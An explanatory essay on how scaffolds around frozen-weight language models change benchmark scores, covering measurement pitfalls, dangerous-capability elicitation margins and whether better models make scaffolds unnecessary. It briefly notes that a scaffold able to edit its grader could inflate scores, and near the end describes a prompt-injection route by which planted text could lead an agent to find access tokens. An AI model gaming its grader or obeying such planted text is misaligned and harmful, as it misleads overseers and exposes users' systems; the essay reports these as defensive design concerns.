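# How far scaffolding can improve an AI model whose weights stay fixed

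## Frozen weights, scaffolds and how gains are measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most products known by a model's name combine the model with a good deal of ordinary software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness. The scaffold writes the model's instructions, runs searches and commands for it, keeps notes between steps and determines when to stop. Engineers can rewrite this software without retraining the model, and the same model may then score much better on the same test. Researchers disagree about what these gains consist of and how large they can get.

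In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers depend on more than one Wikipedia article. One question, which depends on who produced the film *Blow Out*, shows the effect of improving the scaffold. Both scaffolds allowed two searches and at most four uses of the model per attempt. Under the simple starting scaffold (the base scaffold), the second search only restated the question. The page on the producer, George Litto, never came up in 128 attempts, and the model reported that the text did not mention a producer. Under the improved scaffold, the second search used the name found in the first round of reading. The Litto page came up in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

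Qwen3-8B was the same in all 256 attempts. The model consists of about eight billion numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. After that, the weights change only if someone trains the model further. A model whose weights stay fixed is called frozen.

A call is a single use of a model. A program sends the model some text, and the model computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. The program draws one token according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. A call does not change the weights, so the text of the next call must contain all the information the model needs about the task, including its own earlier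 steps. The scaffold composes that text.

Results vary more when the model works as an agent, acting and reading the results over many calls, because an early mistake affects every later step. Anthropic engineers warn in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Overall benchmark scores also vary between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran unchanged setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Scores for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and some variation remained even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token.

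### What a scaffold contains

Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, count the parameters learned in training as part of the model, and the software and configuration that govern its work as part of the scaffold. The scaffold's parts vary between products, but a few appear in many of them.

The prompt is the text that opens a call, containing standing instructions and the task. It may also include worked examples, which can greatly affect performance. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on three classification tests covering diseases, criminal charges and chemical ingredients. The model averaged 27.4% with no examples in the prompt, 34.3% with eight, and 40.8% with all the available examples.

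A model can only produce text, so to use a tool it writes a request in an agreed format, and the scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the next call. Programming scaffolds differ widely in the tools they offer. The minimal mini-SWE-agent offers only the command line, while Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode add separate tools for searching, reading and editing files.

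Memory is whatever the scaffold stores outside the model and puts back into later calls. It can hold a summary of a conversation that has grown too long, facts from earlier tasks, or a skill, which is a written procedure the model can load when needed. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-processing task on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 because it left out one filtering step. With a skill that spelled out the steps, it scored 1.0, whether Opus 4.6 or the far smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written the skill. That example was hand-picked, and across the whole benchmark the best set of skills raised Opus 4.6's score from 25.6% to 31.4%.

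The control loop is the program that makes the calls in order, decides what goes into each one, handles errors and ends the attempt. Small choices in the loop can lower scores a lot. Liu and Han found that OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other scaffolds when all three ran Qwen3.8-27B. The gap was associated with replies that hit the length limit and that OpenCode did not continue.

A verifier checks an answer before the scaffold submits it. Unit tests can check code, and a proof checker can check mathematics. When neither is available, the scaffold can use a model as the judge, which is less reliable. The verifier is separate from the benchmark's grader, which produces the final score. Wei and colleagues gave the scaffold no access to the grader, because a scaffold that could change its own scores could raise them without giving better answers.

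Much of what scaffolds do is simple. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) covers scaffolds that stronger models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tests of reasoning about what other people believe. The most common techniques were forcing the answer into the right format, turning off random sampling, sending different kinds of question to different prompts, and making the model reason step by step. Checking passes and majority votes appeared in only a minority of scaffolds. On one of the benchmarks, builders often replaced the model's judgement with fixed rules in code. Gains from such rules are due to the programmer or model that wrote them and have little to do with the model under test.

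### Hand-built and searched scaffolds

Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are hand-built scaffolds. Their engineers read records of failed attempts, guess at the cause and change something. Scaffold search hands that work to a program. The program

1. runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks and records every step and score;
2. has a proposer, usually another language model, read the records and diagnose the failures;
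3. lets the proposer edit the scaffold;
4. scores the edited version, keeps it if it does better and otherwise goes on with the old one.

Automated prompt optimization is the narrower form of this cycle, in which the proposer may change only the wording and examples in the prompt. Many setups fall between that and letting the proposer rewrite the whole program. Lin and colleagues, for instance, allowed edits to skills on two of their benchmarks and to skills, prompts and memory on the third, but never to the tools.

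The *Meta-Harness* system of Lee and colleagues gives the proposer unusual freedom. It stores the code, scores and full records of every earlier candidate, and the proposer, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches those files as a programmer would. In the most demanding setting, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. On the three classification tests, the resulting scaffold averaged 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one.

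The improved scaffold in the *Blow Out* example came from the same system, which used Claude Opus 5 as the proposer. Opus 5 is a far stronger model than Qwen3-8B, so part of the small model's gain came from Opus 5's judgement about how to search.

### How researchers measure a gain

Researchers state gains in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. That is a gain of 9.5 points, although the number of solved tasks grew by about a fifth.

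Such figures are usually pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves in one attempt, averaged over attempts if there are several. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts, where k is the attempt budget. Two systems with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose that scaffold A always solves the same five tasks out of ten and never solves the others, while scaffold B solves each of the ten on about half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts per task A stays at 50% and B gets close to 100%. Researchers call pass@k at a large k "coverage" and use it to measure how many of the tasks a system is able to solve. In practice, coverage is useful only where a person or a verifier can pick out the correct attempt.

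Real scaffolds show the same split, but less strongly. Kim and colleagues gave every candidate from one search 128 attempts at each of 300 HotpotQA questions, and the candidate with the best pass@1 was not the one with the best pass@128. The amount of computation in an attempt also varies. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, they allowed up to 50 model calls and 50 actions per attempt, so one attempt there can use far more computation than one attempt at a quiz question.

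Scores vary between runs even when nothing changes, so a gain means little unless the size of that variation is known. Liu and Han ran seven models under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran many of the combinations. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. They calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points about half the time, while one on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also found that the scaffold had little effect. It tested three open models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks, and attributes 32% of the variance in success to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold.

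These results make many published gains of a few points doubtful. Scaffolds still matter, because both studies compared finished, competent products, and a crude scaffold can do far worse. Liu and Han mention a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also found real differences between particular scaffolds. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks over two runs.

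Headroom is the gap between the present score and the best possible one. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, named the right disease 82% of the time with its base scaffold, so a better scaffold could add at most 18 points. On the chemistry test it scored 6%, which left up to 94 points to gain. True headroom can be smaller than it looks because some tasks are faulty. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard.

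The choice of grader can also distort measured gains. HotpotQA is usually graded by exact match, so Qwen3-32B got no credit for answering "Marcy Playground was formed first" when the key had only the band's name. Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B by exact match, but above it when Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences. A scaffold that only trimmed answers would have produced a large gain under exact match.

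A search that tries dozens of scaffolds on the same tasks will also find some that do well by chance or because they fit quirks of those tasks. The remedy is to report results on held-out tasks that the search never used. Kim and colleagues used 300 HotpotQA questions for the search, another 300 to choose among the candidates and 300 more for the final measurement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that earlier studies guided their searches with test results from the same benchmarks on which they reported their scores.

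Their other objection is that a search that runs each task five times should be compared with a method that also gets five attempts and the same feedback, which is called a matched budget. Wang and colleagues made such a comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with a budget of five attempts and no access to the tests. Averaged over three models, the starting scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks in a single attempt. When the model made five independent attempts and picked the best itself, it solved 72.3%. Scaffold search solved 67.4%, slightly less than the starting scaffold. In long games, scaffold search did better than plain retrying, so the result depends on the kind of task.

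Researchers disagree about whether changing a frozen model's scaffold only brings out abilities the model already has or can give the model and scaffold together new ones, and about where these gains stop. Some argue that a scaffold only uncovers latent capability, meaning ability the model has but does not show under its present scaffold (the term has rival definitions). Others expect better models to do unaided what scaffolds now do for them, making most scaffolding unnecessary. Still others argue that a model with tools, memory and a dependable verifier is a different system from the model alone and can solve problems that the model by itself cannot.

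## The view that scaffolds only bring out what the model can already do

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities often describe scaffolding as a way to draw out what the model can already do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes elicitation as work that unlocks or enhances a trained model's latent abilities. The techniques it lists include better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and agent scaffolds, which together cover most of what engineers do to improve a frozen model.

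The argument behind this way of talking has four premises:

1. The weights fix how likely the model is to give any particular reply to any particular text.
2. A scaffold does not touch the weights. It only chooses the texts that the model receives and selects among the replies.
3. If the model gives a good reply to a text that does not contain the solution, the model already had the ability to produce that reply.
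4. Any one scaffold misses some of the texts that would draw good replies, and throws away some good replies.

It follows that a better scaffold can make good answers more frequent but cannot add knowledge or skill to the model.

Under Premise 1, a frozen model's weights θ fix a probability p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) for every reply y to every text x. A scaffold can change x, and it can sample several replies and keep one, but it cannot change p<sub>θ</sub>. Premise 3 has a condition about the solution because almost any model can copy an answer from its prompt. Premise 4 is the reason a scaffold can help.

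Many common techniques fit this view well. A majority vote over ten replies can only return an answer that the model gave at least once. The formatting rules common in *AI4AI at Test-Time* only kept a weak model from losing points it could have earned. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) represents a model's abilities as a region with a fixed boundary. Tests reveal part of that region, and better elicitation reveals more of it without moving the boundary.

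### What should happen if the argument is right

If this view is right, gains should flatten once a scaffold supplies the texts that the model handles best and reliably keeps the best replies, because further changes have nothing left to improve. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports gains stopping in this way. On 500 HotpotQA questions, a reasoning model from DeepSeek did best with a one-line prompt. A detailed hand-written prompt scored about 2 points lower, and a prompt from an automated optimizer did no better than the one-liner. The model already gave the short answers that the longer prompts asked for. One edit that the optimizer accepted lowered scores because it told the model to include qualifying phrases, and the graders marked down the longer answers.

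On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, prompt search raised the score by 6 points during optimization, and the gain carried over to the test. The search found its best prompt within the first 220 of 445 scored trials. This plateau alone is weak evidence that the model had reached its limit, because a search also stalls when its proposer stops producing useful new prompts.

A better scaffold should also raise pass@1 far more than coverage. This prediction requires the four premises and a further assumption, that many attempts under a simple scaffold already reach most of what the model can do. If a simple scaffold instead gives the model a poor text on every attempt, a better one can solve tasks that the simple one never solved, even though the ability may have been in the weights all along. This may have happened with the *Blow Out* question, where the simple scaffold never retrieved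 the right page.

If this view is right, a weak model should also fail to match a strong one on hard tasks, however good its scaffold. Scaffolding can recover points that the weak model loses through carelessness, but on hard tasks the missing skill would have to come from the weights. Kim and colleagues found this on hard HotpotQA questions, where none of the 40 scaffolds from one search brought Qwen3-8B to the level of Qwen3-32B.

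### The elicitation gap

The argument matters most to people who decide whether a model is safe to release. They test what the model can do under some scaffold. If someone later builds a better one, the same weights may turn out to be more dangerous than they appeared in the test. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the model does in a test and what it could do under the best scaffold.

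Evaluators try to allow for abilities that their own scaffolds fail to bring out. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, recommended adding a safety margin to test results to cover later improvements, which might come from the developer before the next round of tests or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. METR also ran preliminary experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how much a modest extra effort at elicitation could add. The UK institute sought to license scaffolds from outside developers so that it could test models at closer to their full strength.

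Such allowances make the most sense if the elicitation argument is right, because careful testers can then get close to the ceiling set by the weights and add a margin for the remaining gap. If scaffolds can add new abilities, a test of today's model with today's scaffolds is a much weaker guide to what someone will build around the same weights in two years.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To set a margin, evaluators need some idea of how large later gains might be. An early attempt to estimate this came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results for techniques that improve a model after its main training. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, since ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a knowledge test. They therefore asked how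 much extra computation in training would have bought the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that a model would need in training to reach p* without the technique.
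4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that, on that test, the technique is worth as much as training with five times the computation.

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt, shows how the calculation works. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, given solved examples, beat the version with 175 billion weights working without them. OpenAI trained all the GPT-3 models on the same amount of text, so training computation rose in proportion to size, and the larger model took about 26 times as much. Because the smaller model scored higher, the examples helped it at least as much as a roughly 26-fold increase in training computation would have.

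Most of the techniques came out above 5 and many above 20, while any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Some of the figures are:

| Technique | Does it need extra training? | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost per answer, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 |
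| Step-by-step reasoning | No | About 9 on some arithmetic tests, less on others | Up to 10 |
| LATS, an agent that explores and scores many possible solutions | No | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 |
| Toolformer, a model that uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on factual and arithmetic tests, none on translation | 1 |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Yes, to make the verifier | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 200 |

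Only the first three rows concern frozen models, and in all three the larger model was tested without the technique. For instance, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, which is a much weaker result than beating GPT-4 with LATS. These figures therefore do not show that a scaffold lets a weak model match a strong one when both use it.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warned that individual estimates were noisy. The step-by-step figure came from Google's PaLM models, and the largest of these had too little training for its size, which made the gain look bigger. Data from newer models gave smaller gains. A high figure may also mean only that extra training does little for a particular test. Extrapolating from a few data points gave one estimate of 1.2 million, for extra training and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark. Davidson and colleagues thought some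 of the figures from this method were implausibly high.

For many agents, Davidson and colleagues could not give a figure for how much scaffolding helped, because a language model without tools cannot do the task at all. One such agent used GPT-4 to search the web, plan chemical syntheses and control laboratory equipment. They described tasks like this as entirely new for the model. Supporters of the elicitation argument can reply that GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge and lacked only the means to act on it.

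They also left open whether the total gain from all such techniques has a ceiling. They thought gains from several techniques probably do not multiply, and proposed a safety buffer in the meantime. Developers would treat every measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound and bring in protective measures before the model reached the level that worried them. Their example was an Anthropic policy from 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and met the danger threshold if it passed half the tasks.

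### What evaluators say in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the AI Security Institute said that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. The estimates from 2023 fall in roughly that range, but they are a poor basis for setting the margin on a recent frozen model, because they describe models from the time of GPT-3 and PaLM and several of the techniques changed the weights. The institute also considers elicitation useful for forecasting, since what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models can do.

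METR has measured how much a polished scaffold adds for more recent models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares AI companies' own coding scaffolds with the general ones METR uses. It compares them by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before the scaffold carries out the best one.

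Neither commercial scaffold clearly beat the one it was compared with. When the researcher resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the commercial products because companies build them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. The researcher thought that small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might make both products moderately better.

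This supports the idea that competent scaffolds get similar performance from the same model. It cannot rule out a much better scaffold that nobody has built, so an evaluator's margin has to allow for one too.

Another 2026 paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reports a much larger effect on token use. The choice of scaffold changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while the share of tasks that a given model solved differed by at most 8 points. Most of those differences in success were small enough to be due to chance. This fits the view that the weights largely determine which tasks a model can solve, and the scaffold determines how many tokens it wastes.

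Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found a bigger role for scaffolds in data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. After they allowed for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found almost no effect from scaffolds, but it compared only three finished products on a single benchmark, and the leaderboard's scaffolds are much more varied. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues measured everything against one general-purpose scaffold and had Claude Opus carry out the analysis under their direction.

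On GAIA, a test of general assistant skills, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Testing with a single scaffold can therefore understate one model's ability and make another look better by comparison. Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by testing it with several scaffolds and taking the best result.

### Which premises the other views reject

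People who think a model can do more with a scaffold than alone object mainly to premise 2, that a scaffold only chooses texts and selects replies. Some scaffolds, such as those in *AI4AI at Test-Time* that used fixed rules in code, answer questions themselves. The rules worked on BigToM, a test of reasoning about beliefs, because its questions usually made it clear whether a character had seen an event, and a program could work out the answer from that.

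A scaffold can also bring in information from outside the model. *LLM Capability Limits* applies Bayes' rule to this case. The odds between two possible answers after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each answer. If a text fits two film producers equally well, that ratio is 1, and reading the text doesn't help identify which of them made the film. A page that names the producer changes the ratio. Defenders of the elicitation argument reply that the page is just another text for the model to read, and that the model could already read it.

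That reply depends on premise 3, that the model deserves credit for any good answer to a text that does not contain the solution. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead compares a scaffold to the help that a teacher gives a child, which lets the child do things it could not do alone. On this account, success with frozen weights belongs jointly to the model and the scaffold, and does not show that the model has the skill by itself. A text can give any degree of help between a bare question and a full solution, and premise 3 does not specify how much help it can give before the credit should go to whoever wrote it.

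People who expect better models to make scaffolds unnecessary can accept premises 1 to 3. They doubt that premise 4, that any one scaffold leaves good replies unused, will still matter as models improve. A model that plans its own searches and checks its own work needs less help finding the texts it handles well, so even a simple loop would bring out most of what it can do. If they are right, the elicitation gap comes largely from current models' weaknesses, and evaluators will need a smaller margin for each new generation.

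## The view that better models make scaffolds unnecessary

The expectation that scaffolds will become unnecessary draws on a lesson from the history of AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviewed 70 years of research and concluded that general methods able to use ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better.

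He gave four examples. In chess, most researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, examining very many possible continuations before each move. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat methods based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen, but neural networks that assume much less about images now perform far better.

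Sutton saw the same pattern in all four fields. Building human knowledge into a program always helps in the short term, but the gains later level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning, the two kinds of method he thought could keep improving however much computation was added. He wanted researchers to build programs that can make discoveries, instead of filling programs with discoveries people had already made.

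Four histories chosen by one author cannot prove a general law, and the winning methods kept some built-in structure. The 1997 chess program used special hardware and software, and the vision networks are still built on the assumption that the same small pattern detector is useful everywhere in an image. Sutton's essay also does not discuss language models or scaffolds. If engineers extend its argument to scaffolds, a scaffold can still help today's model, but the next model should need less of that help, and a scaffold kept too long should start to do harm.

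### Components as beliefs about the model

An engineer at Anthropic wrote that every component of a scaffold encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or it may become outdated when a better model arrives.

Context resets became unnecessary within one model generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be near the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take in per call. Summarizing the conversation to free up space did not fix this, so Anthropic's engineers had the scaffold clear the window and start a fresh agent with notes from the old one, which took extra tokens and time. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as having become dead weight, and the engineers dropped them.

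The same engineer built a scaffold of three agents for writing whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported bugs. With Opus 4.5, this scaffold produced a game-making program whose games could be played, while a single agent given the same request produced one whose games did not respond to the player. But the scaffold cost over 20 times as much to run as the single agent, so the engineer tried to simplify it.

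The engineer first cut the scaffold radically, which gave worse results and made it hard to tell which parts mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could drop the rule that the generator build one feature at a time, and the generator still worked coherently for over two hours. The planner stayed, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but moved to the end of the work. It was unnecessary on tasks that Opus 4.6 handled reliably, but on harder ones it still caught faults such as a record button that did not record. These findings are one engineer's judgement of a few applications, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

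Anthropic made a larger cut in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every session, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Its own coding tests showed no measurable loss. The changes included the following:

| Earlier practice | Problem with newer models | Replacement |
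|---|---|---|
| A rule to write almost no comments in code | Some users want comments, and some complex code needs them | An instruction to match the surrounding code |
| Examples of how to use each tool | The model stayed too close to the examples | Tools with options that make their use clear |
| Detailed guidance on code review in every session | Many sessions did not need it | Separate guides that the model opens when it needs them |
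| An instruction to always verify changes to a user interface | A trivial change of wording may not need a check | An explanation of why larger changes need one |

The old rules had good reasons. Without the rule on comments, earlier models often wrote incorrect comments, and Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that only the most advanced models get the shorter prompt and that older ones still get the full version. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* independently captured the prompts and found the same pattern. With the memory feature on, the Opus prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, while the smaller Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received their full 2,094-word prompts. A company that serves several models therefore has to maintain several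 scaffolds.

Old instructions can also make a new model worse. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's advice that developers delete verification instructions written for earlier models, because those instructions make Opus 5 check its work too much. One would expect this harm from Sutton's argument. The evidence for the 80% cut is weaker. Anthropic published no scores or test sizes for it, and as Liu and Han's calculations show, a small test can easily miss a difference of several points.

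### Reasoning models and the scaffolds they replaced

OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described a similar pattern with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, he recalled that engineers used to build elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same work from a single question, and he said the elaborate systems in many ways made the results worse. He expected the scaffolds being built around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, along with routers, which send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model.

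Brown still thought a scaffold was worth building if it improved a product now. He advised developers not to spend six months on something that a new model might make useless within six months. He thought data for training a model on a company's own tasks was a safer investment, because the company could reuse it to train the next model.

Hand-built structure can also stay in a system after models have overcome the weakness it was built to work around. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay that applies Sutton's argument to scaffolds part by part, describes a program that the engineer Lance Martin built to write research reports. In 2024, models could not reliably use tools in a loop, so his program split each report into sections and had separate model calls write them in parallel. By 2025, models could use tools well and he had rebuilt the system around several agents, but he kept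 the parallel writing. The agents coordinated poorly, and the sections did not fit together. The reports improved when he moved all the writing into one final step.

Newer models need fewer of these components partly because companies train them to work without them. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a cycle in which a company trains a model inside a scaffold, the model learns to do what some part of the scaffold did, and engineers delete that part. For instance, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model trained to work across several context windows by condensing its history.

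This limits how far the argument applies to a frozen model. If a component makes up for a real weakness in a set of fixed weights, the weakness and the component's benefit will both last until somebody replaces the weights. Someone can therefore fully accept Sutton's argument and still expect large gains from scaffolding today's models. The lesson mainly affects how much effort to put into scaffolds that will have to be thrown away.

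### Whether the whole scaffold shrinks

The engineers who delete components also add new ones. While Claude Code's system prompt shrank, the product gained automatic memory, skills and many more tools. Some of these additions bring large gains. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when it had to read the full results of its tools and 61.6% when it could write code to filter them first. Filtering let the model decide what to read, but the scaffold had to provide a place to run the code.

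Brown's remarks in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) are also in tension with the idea that scaffolds will disappear. He said that a reasonably good scaffold can keep current models working productively for weeks, whereas little could have gotten a useful week of work out of GPT-3. On this account, a scaffold can do more with a better model. He also warned that the gain from picking the best of five answers can vanish when the methods compared have the same budget.

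The engineer who built the application-building scaffold took a middle position, concluding that as models improve, different scaffolds become useful, but not fewer. The evaluator stopped being useful on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably and Opus 4.5 could not, but it became useful on harder ones. This view fits the builders' accounts better than the stronger claim that scaffolds are becoming unnecessary, although only running the same tests on successive models can show whether the total gain from scaffolding shrinks.

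Good scaffolds still made a large difference to recent models. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all of today's scaffolding. Yet it also cites a result in which Opus 4.5 scored 59.1% under Letta Code, a scaffold designed around long-term memory, and 41.6% under Claude Code. The benchmark rewarded memory, which Claude Code deliberately keeps simple. McAteer, who also expects models to absorb most of the scaffold, cites a test in which the same model scored from 52.4 to 76.2 on the same 106 tasks, depending on the scaffold.

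Many of the people in this dispute sell models or scaffolds, and Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) points out that each kind of company wants customers to believe in its own product. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, for example, has called Claude Code the thinnest possible wrapper over the model. But Anthropic also sells a hosted service for running agents, so its commercial interests are mixed.

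### Scaffolds found by search

People built all of these scaffolds. Scaffold search is harder to judge by Sutton's standard, because search is one of the two methods he recommended.

There is a good case that Sutton's bitter lesson favours scaffold search. Sutton objected to researchers building their own discoveries into programs, and wanted methods that make discoveries themselves. In a scaffold search, no engineer has to guess what the model does badly, and it gets cheaper as computation does. When a new model comes out, engineers can rerun the search, and if the proposer is free to delete components, it can remove those that no longer help, such as a context reset. The proposer should also get better at this as models improve.

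The counterargument is that the search produces a fixed piece of text and code fitted to one model and one set of tasks. An instruction that makes up for a weakness in Qwen3-8B is likely to lose its value with Qwen3-8B's successor, whether a person or a program wrote it. Machine-written scaffolds can also contain the kind of knowledge Sutton warned about. The fixed rules that stronger models wrote for BigToM, a test of reasoning about beliefs, encode knowledge of that test, much as early chess programs encoded experts' knowledge of chess.

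A typical *Meta-Harness* search also tries only about 60 scaffolds, while a chess program gets its strength from examining a very large number of positions. With so few trials, much of the gain must come from the quality of the proposer's ideas, which depends on what the proposer learned in training.

These arguments are compatible, because one concerns the search procedure and the other concerns the scaffold it finds. Sutton's lesson supports running the search again for each new model, but not keeping the old scaffold. Even that support is conditional, because Sutton valued search for its ability to keep improving with more computation, and scaffold search may not do so. The prompt search on MATH-500 found nothing better in the second half of its trials, and five plain attempts beat scaffold search on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Repeated attempts are also a simple kind of search, arguably closer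 to what Sutton had in mind than a program that rewrites instructions.

### What a better model still needs from outside

Some parts of a scaffold supply things that no model has, however capable. Brown gave the example of a person's date of birth. Without web access, a model either knows the date or doesn't, and thinking longer will not help. A larger model may remember more dates, but it cannot know about events after its training or read a company's private files unless something gives it access.

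Memory between calls also has to come from outside the model. Better models can select what to store, which simplifies the program that stores it but doesn't make that program unnecessary.

Permissions are different again, because they exist so that somebody other than the model decides. Even if a better model were very good at judging whether to delete a customer's files, the customer might still want to be asked. McAteer argues that permissions would cease to exist if a model absorbed them. A company can also use the scaffold to record what an agent did, or to require a person's approval before an action that is hard to undo.

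The need for some of these controls grows as models improve. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted service, the model's code ran in the same environment as the access tokens for other systems. An attacker who planted instructions in a text that the model read could get at the tokens just by persuading the model to look around its environment. Anthropic moved the tokens out of reach rather than rely on the obvious remedy of limiting what each token could do. That remedy assumed that the model could not do much damage with a limited token, and Anthropic did not want to depend on this as its models became more capable. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that security became harder as agents began to run for longer and touch more systems.

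The evaluator in the application-building scaffold both made up for models' tendency to praise their own work and tested whether the buttons worked, which nobody can be sure of without running the application. A better model may no longer need a separate critic, but it will still need a way to run the code.

*The Answer to the Harness Question* makes a related distinction between what the user wants and how to get it, and predicts that only the instructions on how to do the work will go out of date. Even a very capable model has to learn from somebody which of several acceptable results its user prefers.

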